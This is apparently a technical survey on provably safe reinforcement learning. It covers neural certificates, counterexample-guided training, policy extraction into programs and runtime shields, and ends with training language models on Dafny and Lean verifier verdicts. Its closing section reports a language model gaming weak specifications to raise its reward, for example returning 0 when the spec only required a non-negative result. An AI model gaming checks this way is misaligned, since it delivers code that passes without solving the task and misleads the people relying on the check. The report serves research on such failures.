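- $V(x) \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state
- $V(x) - V(x') \ge \epsilon$ at every state outside the goal with $V(x) \le \beta$

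A run begins at or below $\beta$ and goes down from there, so it can't reach an unsafe state. Since $V$ has a lower limit, it can't keep falling by $\epsilon$ forever, and the run must reach the goal. (A plain barrier function drops the goal and asks only that $V$ stay at or below $\beta$.)

A guarantee that the system eventually reaches the goal can allow a very long time. Mandal and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, and set $V$ to −10 in the goal. If $V$ never goes below −10, the argument guarantees arrival only within 110 million steps, though most of the controllers they simulated arrived in 50 to 60. Anyone who needs a practical deadline has to choose a larger $\epsilon$ or write the deadline into the specification.

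### Certificates for random dynamics

If gusts of wind push the system about, no policy can guarantee that $V$ falls at every step. It is enough that $V$ falls on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, and a supermartingale certificate is a function of the state that behaves this way. To prove that the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least $p$, it is enough that

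- $V$ is never negative, and is at most 1 at every start
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state
- the expected value of $V(x')$ is at least $\epsilon$ below $V(x)$ at every state outside the target where $V$ is below $1/(1-p)$

If $V$ starts at 1 and its average never rises, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Otherwise, the runs that reach 100 would alone pull the average above 1.

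If the hand-worked system also has a random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and $k = 0.5$, the expected next value of $x^2$ is $0.49x^2 + 0.01$. This is lower than $x^2$ only when $|x|$ is above about 0.14, because closer to zero the disturbance increases $x^2$ by more, on average, than the controlled dynamics reduce it. The target therefore has to be a region, such as $|x| \le 0.2$. If the starts lie between −1 and 1 and a state is unsafe when $|x| \ge 10$, then $V = x^2$ is at most 1 at every start and at least 100 at every unsafe state, so the certificate proves a success probability of at least 99 per cent. The real probability is far higher, but proving more would require a function that rises more steeply towards the unsafe states.

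In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced neural certificates of this kind that cover unlimited time. Their method can train a policy from scratch, verify a fixed one, or fine-tune one that fails, and they validated it on three reinforcement learning tasks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to systems that change continuously over time, including a randomly disturbed pendulum under a neural controller.

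Steepness makes these certificates hard to check. A verifier can check a continuous region by testing a grid of states and using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover the states in between. Suppose the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 at every grid point, and the difference between its two sides can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. To guarantee the inequality everywhere, every state must then lie within 0.01 of a grid point. That takes 100 points for one variable between −1 and 1, and 100 million for four such variables (measuring distance by the variable that differs most).

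The value of a certificate for a success probability of 99.9999 per cent has to increase from 1 to a million, so its Lipschitz constant can be enormous. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) have the network represent the certificate's logarithm, which increases only from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, they consistently verified specifications at that probability.

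### Training the certificate and the policy

Few systems come with a formula like the braking car's, so most methods make $V$ a neural network and train it with the policy. The conditions turn directly into a loss. For the three conditions of Mandal and colleagues, the part that enforces the decrease is an average over sampled states:

$$L_{\text{decrease}} = \text{average of}\ \max\left(0,\ \delta + \epsilon + V(x') - V(x)\right)$$

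A second term, $\max(0, \delta + V(x) - \beta)$, does the same for the starting states. Each term is zero once its condition holds with a small margin $\delta$, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The gradients of both terms change the weights of $V$. The first term's gradient also changes the weights of the policy, because $V(x')$ depends on $x'$, which depends on the action. This requires the environment model to be differentiable, but only across one step, so the gradient doesn't explode the way it can over 200 steps.

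Zero loss on the samples proves nothing about the states in between, so the training runs inside a counterexample loop:

1. Train an initial policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Sample states, and train $V$ and the policy together until the loss is zero.
3. Have the verifier search for any state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, sample more states close to it, add them to the data and return to step 2.
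5. If it proves that there is none, stop.

Sampling around the counterexample is meant to fix failures throughout its neighbourhood instead of at one point. Mandal and colleagues also cut the learning rate fifty-fold for retraining to keep the networks from overfitting to the latest failures.

A counterexample is more useful here than in ordinary retraining because it is a single state at which an inequality fails by a known amount, so there is no need to decide how many steps to go back. The check is also smaller. Mandal and colleagues use two layers of 20 units for the policy and two layers of 30 for the certificate. The decrease condition involves the policy once and the certificate twice, for a total of 160 units. Unrolling the policy alone over a 50-step run would involve 2,000 units.

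The network can also get around the decrease condition, which applies only where $V \le \beta$, by giving as many states as possible a value above $\beta$. Only the loss on starting states penalizes this, so Mandal and colleagues make sure that the data contain enough of these states, especially from parts of the starting region that no earlier certificate covers.

### Three tools and their results

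Mandal and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another while keeping to a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Three networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, each with two layers, docked every time in 4,000 simulated runs each, but their safety varied widely. The network with 16 units per layer kept to the speed limit in 30 per cent of runs, the one with 32 in 5 per cent, and the one with 64 in 100 per cent.

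They then tried to train certified policies for five starting regions, squares that extended from 1 to 5 metres on each side of the target. Each region got five trials with a limit of 12 hours. The plain method succeeded in one trial out of 25, on the smallest region. (It was their own implementation of earlier work, so another version might do better.)

Two changes helped a great deal. One was to set $V$ by hand in the goal and unsafe states, so the network only has to learn it elsewhere. All five trials then succeeded for starts within 2 metres, taking about two hours on average. Two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres, and none succeeded from farther away.

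The other change was to chain several policies. Each new policy only has to bring the spacecraft from a larger region into one that an earlier certificate already covers, where the earlier policy takes over. A chain of five stages covered starts within 11 metres and took 5.7 hours to produce. That time is the sum of the fastest of five trials at each stage, and the chain begins with the 3-metre certificate, which three of five trials failed to produce. The result is still a large gain over a method that timed out at 4 metres.

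*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents a general tool for finding certificates. The user specifies the equations and the regions, and the tool trains small networks and checks them with an SMT solver. When it also trains a controller, it adds a separate loss that rewards motion towards the origin, regardless of the current certificate.

The experiments covered 17 benchmark problems, each run ten times with different random seeds. All ten runs succeeded on 12 problems, nine of ten succeeded on four problems, and seven of ten succeeded on the remaining one. Mean times ranged from 0.2 seconds to about two minutes. For one problem with three state variables, the time varied from 1.3 to 312 seconds depending on the seed, so restarting a slow run may well be quicker than waiting for it.

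These problems are small. The one with seven successes has eight state variables, but it has no controller to train and its certificate network is linear. The problems with a trained controller have at most three state variables. Edwards and colleagues note that their loop isn't guaranteed to end, and they count a run as a failure if it hasn't finished after 25 or 100 rounds, depending on the property.

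Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, train barriers that hold under disturbances. They use the opposite sign, so $h(x) \ge 0$ marks the states from which the system can stay safe. For each such state there must be an action with

$$h(x') \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + L\,w_{\max}$$

where $x'$ is the next state without the disturbance, $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $h$ and $w_{\max}$ is the largest disturbance. If $h$ changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and a gust can move the state by 0.04, the action has to leave a margin of 0.12.

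The condition has to hold only where $h \ge 0$, but nobody knows that region until training is over. Earlier methods fixed a region in advance and required the condition everywhere in it, which can rule out good barriers. Shakhesi and colleagues use a loss that depends on the current sign of $h$. A sampled state inside the region adds to the loss if the condition fails. If the condition holds at a state outside the region, the system can step safely from there into the region, so the state could have belonged to it. Such states also add to the loss, which pushes the region to grow.

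The method took about eight minutes on a laptop for a system with two variables and about 12 for a cart-pole with four. The cart-pole problem really has only two dimensions, though. The safe set limits only the pole's angle and angular velocity, the learned function contains only those two variables, and the cart's position and velocity don't affect them in the equations. The proof also doesn't cover the cart running off the track.

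The published barrier function $h$ is also more restrictive than it needs to be. When the pole is momentarily still, it allows a lean of about 44 degrees to one side but only 30 to the other. The cart and pole are symmetric, so the mirror image of the region must be just as safe, and the barrier therefore excludes starting states that a policy could handle. Shakhesi and colleagues deliberately limit $h$ to a quadratic polynomial so that it is quick to evaluate while the system runs. They train a neural policy alongside it only as a guide and then discard it.

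### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

A counterexample loop gets no training signal when the verifier returns "unknown" and the loss on the samples is already zero. Certified training addresses this by computing the loss from the verifier's bounds.

Go back to the hand-worked system with $k = 0.25$, and look at the states between 0.9 and 1.1. The next state is $0.95x$, so $V$ falls everywhere and no counterexample exists. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic tries to prove that $F = V(x) - V(x')$ is positive. It finds that $V(x)$ is at least 0.81 and that $V(x')$ is at most 1.09, which gives only $F \ge -0.28$. The proof fails. But the bound is itself a formula that contains $k$:

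$$\underline{F}(k) = 0.81 - 1.21\,(1.2-k)^2$$

The proof fails at $k = 0.25$, but the bound has a slope of 2.3 there, so the learner can get closer to a proof by raising $k$. From about $k = 0.39$, the bound is positive and the verifier proves the claim.

The same thing works for networks because bound propagation, as in alpha-beta-CROWN, consists of ordinary differentiable operations. Li and colleagues describe the full procedure in their tutorial. It divides the region into boxes and minimises

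$$L = \text{average over boxes of}\ \max\left(0,\ -\underline{F}(\text{box})\right)$$

where $\underline{F}$ is the verifier's lower bound on $F$. If training can't get the bound above zero on some box, the procedure splits that box and carries on with the pieces. It can keep the loss on counterexamples as well, and smaller boxes make counterexamples easier to find.

In the example, splitting alone would also have worked. Even the crude bounds prove the claim at $k = 0.25$ with eight equal pieces, though not quite with four. A proof can therefore come from more computation or from a different policy. Certified training uses both, and it can change a policy that was already safe.

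Li and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples alone often needs a specially designed starting point for the networks and may produce a model that is hard to verify. They report, in one sentence without details of the runs, that certified training gave a model that was five times faster to verify for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions. Haoyu Li and Huan Zhang also co-wrote the paper the method comes from, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). The claim is plausible, since the loss directly rewards what the verifier measures, but an independent comparison would be very useful.

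Some evidence also suggests that bounds in the loss don't always help. In the cart-pole experiment with 160,000 boxes, one of the two networks trained with a verification-style safety term had a smaller provably safe share than the network trained by imitation alone.

A policy can be trained on bounds without a certificate. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses differentiable bounds on the states that a system can reach within a fixed number of steps, with a neural network as the environment model. Wu and colleagues lengthen the horizon gradually during training. This makes sense because excess width compounds. If the bounds become 50 per cent too wide at every step, they and their gradient are useless long before step 200. The researchers also train several policies for different starting states, and reuse earlier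 verification work, since each gradient step changes the network only slightly.

They report much better results than existing safe reinforcement learning methods on several systems with fixed and moving obstacles. Their guarantee holds only up to the horizon, which they acknowledge is clearly weaker than a certificate. They defend this trade-off as pragmatic because the proofs covered the whole episode in their experiments. The specification requires nothing more for a task that ends, such as CartPole with its 200 steps.

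### When training doesn't produce a certificate

A safe policy may have no certificate of the form the engineer chose. Consider a system with two variables that follows

$$x_1' = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.5x_2$$

Every run goes to zero, but $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ isn't a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 1 to 4.25 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5). The weighted sum $x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$ is a Lyapunov function. If an engineer insists on the unweighted sum, training will register a violation at (0, 1), and the gradient will push the policy to change even though the policy is fine there.

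The loss on the samples then levels off above zero, and the verifier keeps returning states from the same area. Simulating the policy from those states helps to tell the two cases apart. If the runs fail, the policy needs improving. If they all succeed, the problem is more likely to be the certificate, and it makes sense to give it a larger network or more terms. It also helps to freeze a controller that is known to be good and train only the certificate. If even that doesn't work, there is no point in training both.

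Loose bounds can also make the policy overcautious, because the learner can often satisfy the verifier by making the policy gentler or the certified region smaller. In the extreme case, a car that never sets off satisfies the barrier condition for braking. Signs of this problem are that every sampled state satisfies the inequality by a wide margin, the verifier returns "unknown" without a counterexample, and the average return falls as the proven share of the region rises. One remedy is to split the boxes further before changing the policy, which takes more computation but leaves the policy as it is. Giving the bound a smaller weight in the loss also helps, as does adding a goal condition that a motionless system can't meet.

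Checking a certificate can also be slow when there are many state variables. A certificate removes the long horizon from the check, but the inequality still has to hold across a whole region, including states that no run ever visits. Shakhesi and colleagues say that their verification time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in the eight-variable problem of Edwards and colleagues, checking took about three-quarters of the time. In a log, this problem shows up as a small number of rounds, with each check taking longer than the last. Adding samples won't fix it. Chaining certificates, as with the spacecraft, keeps each region small, and it may also be possible to leave out variables that neither the specification nor the relevant equations depend on, as in the cart-pole example.

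## Replacing or guarding the network with a program that can be checked

A certificate reduces the check to a single step, but the verifier still has to analyse the network. When the network is too large for that, an engineer can search for a policy in a smaller class that is easier to check, such as decision trees or short programs made of linear formulas. The small policy can replace the network, or run alongside it and take over when the network is about to do something unsafe. Either way, it usually helps to train a network first, because the search works better with a good network to imitate.

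### Copying the network into a decision tree

VIPER, the algorithm introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turns a trained network into a decision tree. The obvious method would be to run the network, record its actions and fit a tree to the records. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited, for which there are no examples. VIPER therefore collects examples from the tree's own runs, as an older method called DAGGER does, and also gives some states more weight than others:

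1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. (In the first round, run the network.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a training set in which each state appears in proportion to its weight $w(s)$.
4. Fit a new tree and go back to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

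The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the network's expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ once and then follows its usual policy. Suppose a CartPole run has 150 steps left. If the pole is almost upright, a wrong push might reduce the return by 1, so the weight is 1. If the pole is tipping fast at 11 degrees and a wrong push would end the run after two steps, the weight is 148. The dangerous state then appears 148 times as often in the tree's training data.

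If every disagreement with the network counts equally, the most accurate copy can be the worst policy. The paper constructs an environment in which one policy disagrees with the network on a tiny share of steps and earns no reward, while another disagrees on a much larger share and loses less than one point.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect rewards on cart-pole, the toy Pong game and a version of Atari Pong that supplies positions instead of pixels. They were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's trees, though *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that even smaller trees can perform as well. A more basic problem, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), is that a policy copied from a network into a tree performs poorly whenever the tree can't approximate the network well.

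VIPER also doesn't use the specification. The verifier sees the tree only when it is finished, and for toy Pong it found a counterexample. The experimenters fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game rather than the policy. For cart-pole, the paper states a safety property without a time limit, but the check it describes covers only ten steps and uses linear equations. (The later audit with *VESPA* found real failures in 20 of 21 extracted trees.)

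### Finding a program together with its proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, make the proof part of the search. Their programs consist of linear formulas joined by if-statements. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the engineer supplies the form $u = \theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$, and the search fills in the two weights. In one case it found

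$$u = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

which pushes against both the lean and the motion.

An evolution strategy finds the weights by scoring each candidate on how closely its actions match the network's during a run, with a large penalty for unsafe states. Because the score is graded and there are very few weights, this avoids both problems that evolution strategies have when training a large network from only a pass-or-fail verdict.

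A solver then searches for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave. Zhu and colleagues define this set as the states where a polynomial barrier function $E$ is zero or less, and require that $E$ never increases from one step to the next. Any average of two polynomials that meet these conditions also meets them, so the problem is convex. The solver therefore can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as can happen when training a neural certificate.

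Often no single linear formula is safe from every start, so the method divides the starts among several:

1. Pick a start that no invariant covers yet.
2. Find a program that imitates the network from all the starts, and look for an invariant.
3. If the solver finds none, halve the region around the chosen start and try again with only the starts inside it.
4. If it finds one, store the program with its invariant and go back to step 1.
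5. Stop when the invariants cover all the starts.

The stored pairs become one program, in which each if-statement tests whether the state lies in a given invariant. In an example with a nonlinear spring, the first formula was $0.39x - 1.41y$, where $x$ is the position and $y$ the velocity. Its invariant did not contain the starting state (2.249, 2). The search used that state as a counterexample and found a second formula, $0.88x - 2.34y$, whose invariant contained the remaining starting states.

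A counterexample in this loop is only an initial state that no proof covers, and the program may still be safe when it starts there. The loop may also never end, because the region around an initial state keeps shrinking if the system can't be kept safe when it starts there or if the formulas are too simple.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear program to control the pendulum directly, without a network, while limiting the push to between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe one, despite a lot of tuning. With a network to imitate, the search found one quickly. This is only one task, but the result fits the argument behind VIPER that networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, not because simpler policies can't express the same behaviour.

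### Measuring how far the proof falls short

In Zhu and colleagues' loop, a failed proof only makes the search try a smaller region. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) presents VEL, a tool that gets a number from the failed proof and uses it to improve the program.

VEL runs reachability analysis on the program, which gives a set of possible states for each time interval. It encloses each set in a box $S$ and measures the worst violation anywhere in the box. For a requirement of the form $a \cdot x \le b$, the loss is

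$$L(S) = \max_{x \in S}\ \max(0,\ a \cdot x - b)$$

Losses combine much as robustness values do, with the sign reversed. The loss of the whole program is the maximum of two values: the largest safety loss over time and the loss for missing the goal at the end. Because the boxes contain every possible run, a loss of zero proves that the program satisfies the specification.

Suppose the system has to finish with $x$ between −0.05 and 0.05, and the last box runs from −0.02 to 0.09. The loss is 0.04. If a small change to the program lowers the box's upper end to 0.07, the loss falls to 0.02. Both versions fail verification, but the lower loss gives the learner evidence that the change helped.

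The reachability tool, Flow\*, can't be differentiated, so VEL also uses an evolution strategy, which estimates the slope by comparing pairs of opposite changes to the program's weights. Each pair takes two runs of the verifier, which is practical only because the programs are so small. The oscillator program has two linear formulas and one condition, with nine numbers in total. By the earlier formula for evolution strategies, ten random changes to nine weights give a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the true slope, compared with 0.03 for a network with 10,000 weights.

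The loss includes the verifier's over-approximation, so the search can make progress even when the verifier rejects a program that is actually safe, as in certified training. The oscillator program reached its goal in every simulation Wang and Zhu tried, but the verifier's boxes kept growing and the proof failed. VEL changed the weights until the boxes fitted inside the goal.

Wang and Zhu obtained proofs for all 14 of their benchmark tasks. Seven of the programs passed at the first check, so only the other seven test the new method, which took between 2 and 196 seconds on each. They also trained networks for the same tasks and ran two specialised verifiers on them. For four tasks, neither verifier could prove the network correct. For adaptive cruise control, the check took about 1,500 seconds for the network and 6 for the program. For MountainCar, the program took longer to check than the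 network (233 seconds compared with 52), because VEL isn't optimised for systems that switch between different equations.

VEL's cart-pole program passed in nine seconds, with nearly the same starting states and limits as the running case. *VESPA* never proved a cart-pole tree safe for 200 steps. Part of the reason is probably that VEL's programs vary the force smoothly, while a tree jumps between full left and full right at its thresholds.

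Many of the benchmarks have very small starting regions, only 0.02 wide in each direction for the oscillator. Wang and Zhu also acknowledge that the loss can settle above zero. The engineer then has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and has to try a richer program or a tighter verifier.

### Running the program as a shield

A checkable program often performs worse than the network it imitates. A shield makes it possible to keep the network. It is a checked component that looks at each action the network proposes and replaces the action if it could lead out of a safe set. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the program, $\varphi$ for the program's invariant and $P(s,a)$ for the set of states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. The combined policy is

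$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The car that needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop makes a decision every tenth of a second, and its safe set contains the states from which it can still stop before the barrier. At 20 m/s, it needs 40 metres. If it is 42 metres from the barrier, the shield lets the network keep driving, because the car will be at 40 metres at the next decision and can just stop from there. At 41 metres, another tenth of a second without braking would leave it at 39 metres, which is too close, so the shield brakes, overriding the network that would have waited until 30 metres.

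The proof does not depend on the network. The system starts inside $\varphi$, and every action that the shield allows or the program takes leads to a state in $\varphi$. The system therefore stays in $\varphi$ forever, even if the network's weights are random. The proof covers only the combined system, and the network by itself is as unsafe as before.

When the environment model has finitely many states, software can build a shield directly from the specification. The software first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state. Using this method on a continuous system requires first dividing its states into a finite number of regions. Zhu and colleagues note that automatic tools often take hours to do this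 with only four variables. Their shields use polynomial invariants instead.

They tested these shields on 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each system. In the pendulum case, the specification limited the lean to 23 degrees. The network alone violated the specification in 60 runs. With the shield, it had no violations, and the program replaced only 65 of the five million decisions. The table shows four of the eight systems on which the network alone had unsafe runs.

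| System | State variables | Unsafe runs, network alone | Actions replaced | Time to find the program | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 1,107 s | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 998 s | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 1,217 s | 39 | 55 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 618 s | 694 | 1,135 |

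No shielded system failed, and the shielded network settled faster than the program alone in all 15 cases. Seven of the 15 networks never failed even without the shield, so those cases show only that the shield did no harm.

The shield often replaces many more actions than there are unsafe runs. In the platoon, the network proposed another unsafe action right after each correction, so the program stepped in repeatedly until the cars reached a state that the network could handle. In the oscillator, 74 per cent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The others were unnecessary because the search had made the program too restrictive.

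### Improving the shield during training

A shield can also protect the system while the network is still learning, which matters if the training takes place on a real machine. But a fixed shield may be so cautious that the network never gets to try the best actions. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, address this with REVEL, which alternates between improving the network and improving the shield. It begins with a hand-built shield and a proof that the shield is safe, then repeats three steps:

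1. Train a network to imitate the shield.
2. Improve the network with ordinary policy gradients while the shield guards it.
3. Search for a new shield that imitates the guarded network as closely as possible and is still provably safe.

The shields are piecewise linear. Step 3 makes a shield more flexible by splitting a region of states in two and fitting a separate linear formula to each part. After each gradient step, it moves the formula's weights back into a range where the verifier has already proven every formula safe. The verifier never has to analyse the network. Anderson and colleagues say that the best tools available couldn't verify any of their networks within half an hour.

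The experiments compared REVEL on ten tasks with two algorithms that lack its guarantee. DDPG, a standard algorithm, was penalized for violations, and CPO is designed to keep violations low. Each still violated the specification during training on eight of the tasks. On the pendulum, DDPG averaged 92 violations per training run and CPO averaged 9,906. REVEL's policies are safe throughout training in the worst-case model, and they performed as well as DDPG's or better on seven tasks.

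Updating the shield gave better results than a fixed shield on four tasks, with a large difference on two. In adaptive cruise control, where the aim is to follow another car closely, the fixed shield made the car slow down earliest. REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later, without crashing.

On eight of the ten tasks, shield updates took an average of 87 per cent of the training time. For one driving task, they took about seven hours, while the network updates took 16 minutes. On the remaining two tasks, the safety properties were simple and the shield updates took less than two minutes.

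Like any safety filter, the shield can also slow learning, because when it replaces the network's action, the outcome gives no useful information about the action the network chose. Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on REVEL's performance that gets worse as the shield intervenes more often.

### Checking only where the network might fail

Zhu and colleagues' shields added between 2 and 21 per cent to the running time, since each decision needs only a prediction and a polynomial. Shields that call a solver at every step can be far slower. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured slowdowns of 31 to 40 times in Particle World, a simple navigation task, although the shield changed only about 8 per cent of the actions. (They gave the shield 1,000 formulas to enforce, which inflates the figure.)

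They had trained more than 250 networks for the task and picked the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for each network. So the shield was necessary, but most of its checks were on inputs the network already handled safely.

Their method finds those inputs in advance. A fast sampling tool divides the input space into boxes and labels each one as probably safe or unsafe. Marabou, a sound verifier, then tries to confirm the safe labels, and any box with a counterexample becomes unsafe. The network runs unguarded in the confirmed boxes, and the shield switches on everywhere else. The unsafe boxes, around 60,000 of them, were too many to search at every step, so the program merges neighbouring ones into larger boxes. The merged boxes can include some safe inputs, which wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

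In Particle World, the shield was then active 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the slowdown fell to a factor of between 13 and 22. Verification took about two hours per network on a cluster, but only has to be done once. In a second task, where a robot navigates using local sensors, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. For this task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so the boxes were only probably safe and the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

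Retraining the network invalidates the map of safe boxes, because the proof for each box covers only one set of weights. Zhu and colleagues' shield remains valid after retraining, because its proof doesn't involve the network.

### What the guarantee costs

A more detailed, higher-degree invariant causes fewer interventions but can be harder to find. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but it found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds and one of degree 8 in 24 seconds. The degree 8 invariant reduced interventions by about a quarter. For the eight-car platoon, the search at degree 8 timed out. In a self-driving task, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4 per cent and raised the running-time overhead from 7 to 27 per cent. It makes sense to start with a low degree and raise it only if the logs contain many unnecessary interventions.

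A shield also has to keep working for as long as the system runs. If it crashes, responds too late or receives a wrong position from a sensor, the network is unguarded. Wang and Zhu consider it an advantage of VEL that a verified program needs no shield, though that program also relies on its sensors and on the environment model. Whether to keep the network depends on how much performance it adds. In the cart-pole experiment, the program alone took almost three times as long to settle. For a simulated electric motor, the two were nearly equal (12.2 steps and 11.9), so a motor like that hardly needs the network.

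If the machine changes, the old proof no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart's pole by 0.15 metres and kept the old network, which then failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. They found a new shield in 239 seconds, and it prevented all three failures by replacing eight of the network's actions. Training a new network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But someone has to notice the change and measure it. A sudden rise in the shield's interventions is a useful warning, and so is a real state outside the set the model predicted.

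*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield without an exact model. It estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in this worst case. With more samples, the ranges shrink and the policy can collect more reward. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the true probabilities could lie outside the estimated ranges.

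Practical tools for shielding have developed slowly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, even though the theory is well developed, and presents software that adds them to Gymnasium environments. The user still has to write a model of the environment that leaves out irrelevant details but keeps everything that affects safety, which takes considerable expertise.

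### Cameras and other rich inputs

Critics can reasonably object that small programs work only for problems that were already easy to describe. The programs in these experiments read at most 18 numbers, each with a clear meaning such as an angle or a speed. A robot with a camera receives millions of pixel values, and no short formula over pixels can detect a person in the way.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* replies that safety-critical systems can reasonably be expected to supply positions and speeds, because most proofs need a model written in those terms anyway. This is true, but it moves the difficulty to the software that turns images into positions. If that software misses a pedestrian, the program can behave exactly as proved and still hit them.

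Zhu and colleagues' better reply is that the program doesn't have to do the whole task. They cite experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but couldn't learn to walk efficiently. A network can use the camera to decide where to go, while a simple program with a distance sensor makes sure the robot stops in time. This works when the danger depends on a few measurable quantities, but not for a rule such as "don't damage anything valuable", because the program would have to recognise what is valuable.

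Another approach is to learn the model that the shield uses. *RECREG* (2026) includes a version built on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its environment and uses it to predict future states. The shield uses these predictions and a learned safety critic to judge whether an action is safe. Nobody has to write down the equations, but the guarantee holds only if the learned model is well calibrated. That is hard to check for a network trained on rich inputs, so the method reintroduces much of the problem that the small program was supposed to avoid.

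Richer programs, including ones that language models write, might also help because they can contain loops, memory and calls to other verified code. But the checker then has to handle all of these.

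## Training language models on the verdicts of a proof checker

Software engineers have checkers for programs with loops, memory and calls to other code. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what the code requires and what it ensures, and an SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets this specification on every input. Verus does the same for Rust programs. Lean is a proof assistant, in which the author writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Language models can write in all three languages, so they can be trained on the verdicts of each checker.

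### What the checker proves

The policy is now a language model that observes a task written as text, and its action is a whole program or proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A Dafny program has to search an array for a number $x$ and return the first position where it occurs, or the array's length if it doesn't occur. A simple loop can do this, but Dafny also needs a loop invariant, here the condition that $x$ has not occurred before the current position. Annotations like this have no effect when the program runs, but without them the solver often can't complete the proof. They tend to be harder for models to write than the program itself.

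If Dafny accepts the program, the program is correct on every array, but the proof doesn't cover the model, whose next program may be wrong. For many uses this is fine, because a developer can discard every program the checker rejects, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions. An unreliable model then only wastes time.

According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee of an accepted Lean proof depends on the statement fixed in advance, the axioms the proof may use, and the kernel. Of these, the statement causes the most trouble in training.

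### Rewards within a group

GRPO, the group method described earlier, here compares the verdicts on several programs for the same task. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group, so program $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one program in eight passes, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four pass, each pass gets 1 and each failure gets −1, so a pass has a stronger effect on the model when passes are rare.

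Eight failures still give no signal, so trainers often add partial credit. In the first experiment of Tan's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one program out of eight compiles and none verifies. Its reward is only 0.1, but dividing by the spread gives it a weight of 2.65, the same as a verified program gets when the other seven don't compile. This pushes the model hard towards code that compiles. Once all eight programs compile, their rewards are equal and the signal disappears until one of them verifies.

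### How weak specifications raised the score

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming exercises with Dafny specifications, using about 200,000 verifier calls, and tested it on 265 other exercises. In this run, mentioned earlier, the average reward on the test exercises rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent.

To find out what the model had learned, Tan read its answers to five test exercises that the training run had logged at every checkpoint. The programs had become short, and they hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. They showed three patterns:

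- **Trivial specifications.** An exercise called Cowbell Packing required only that the result be zero or more. The model returned 0.
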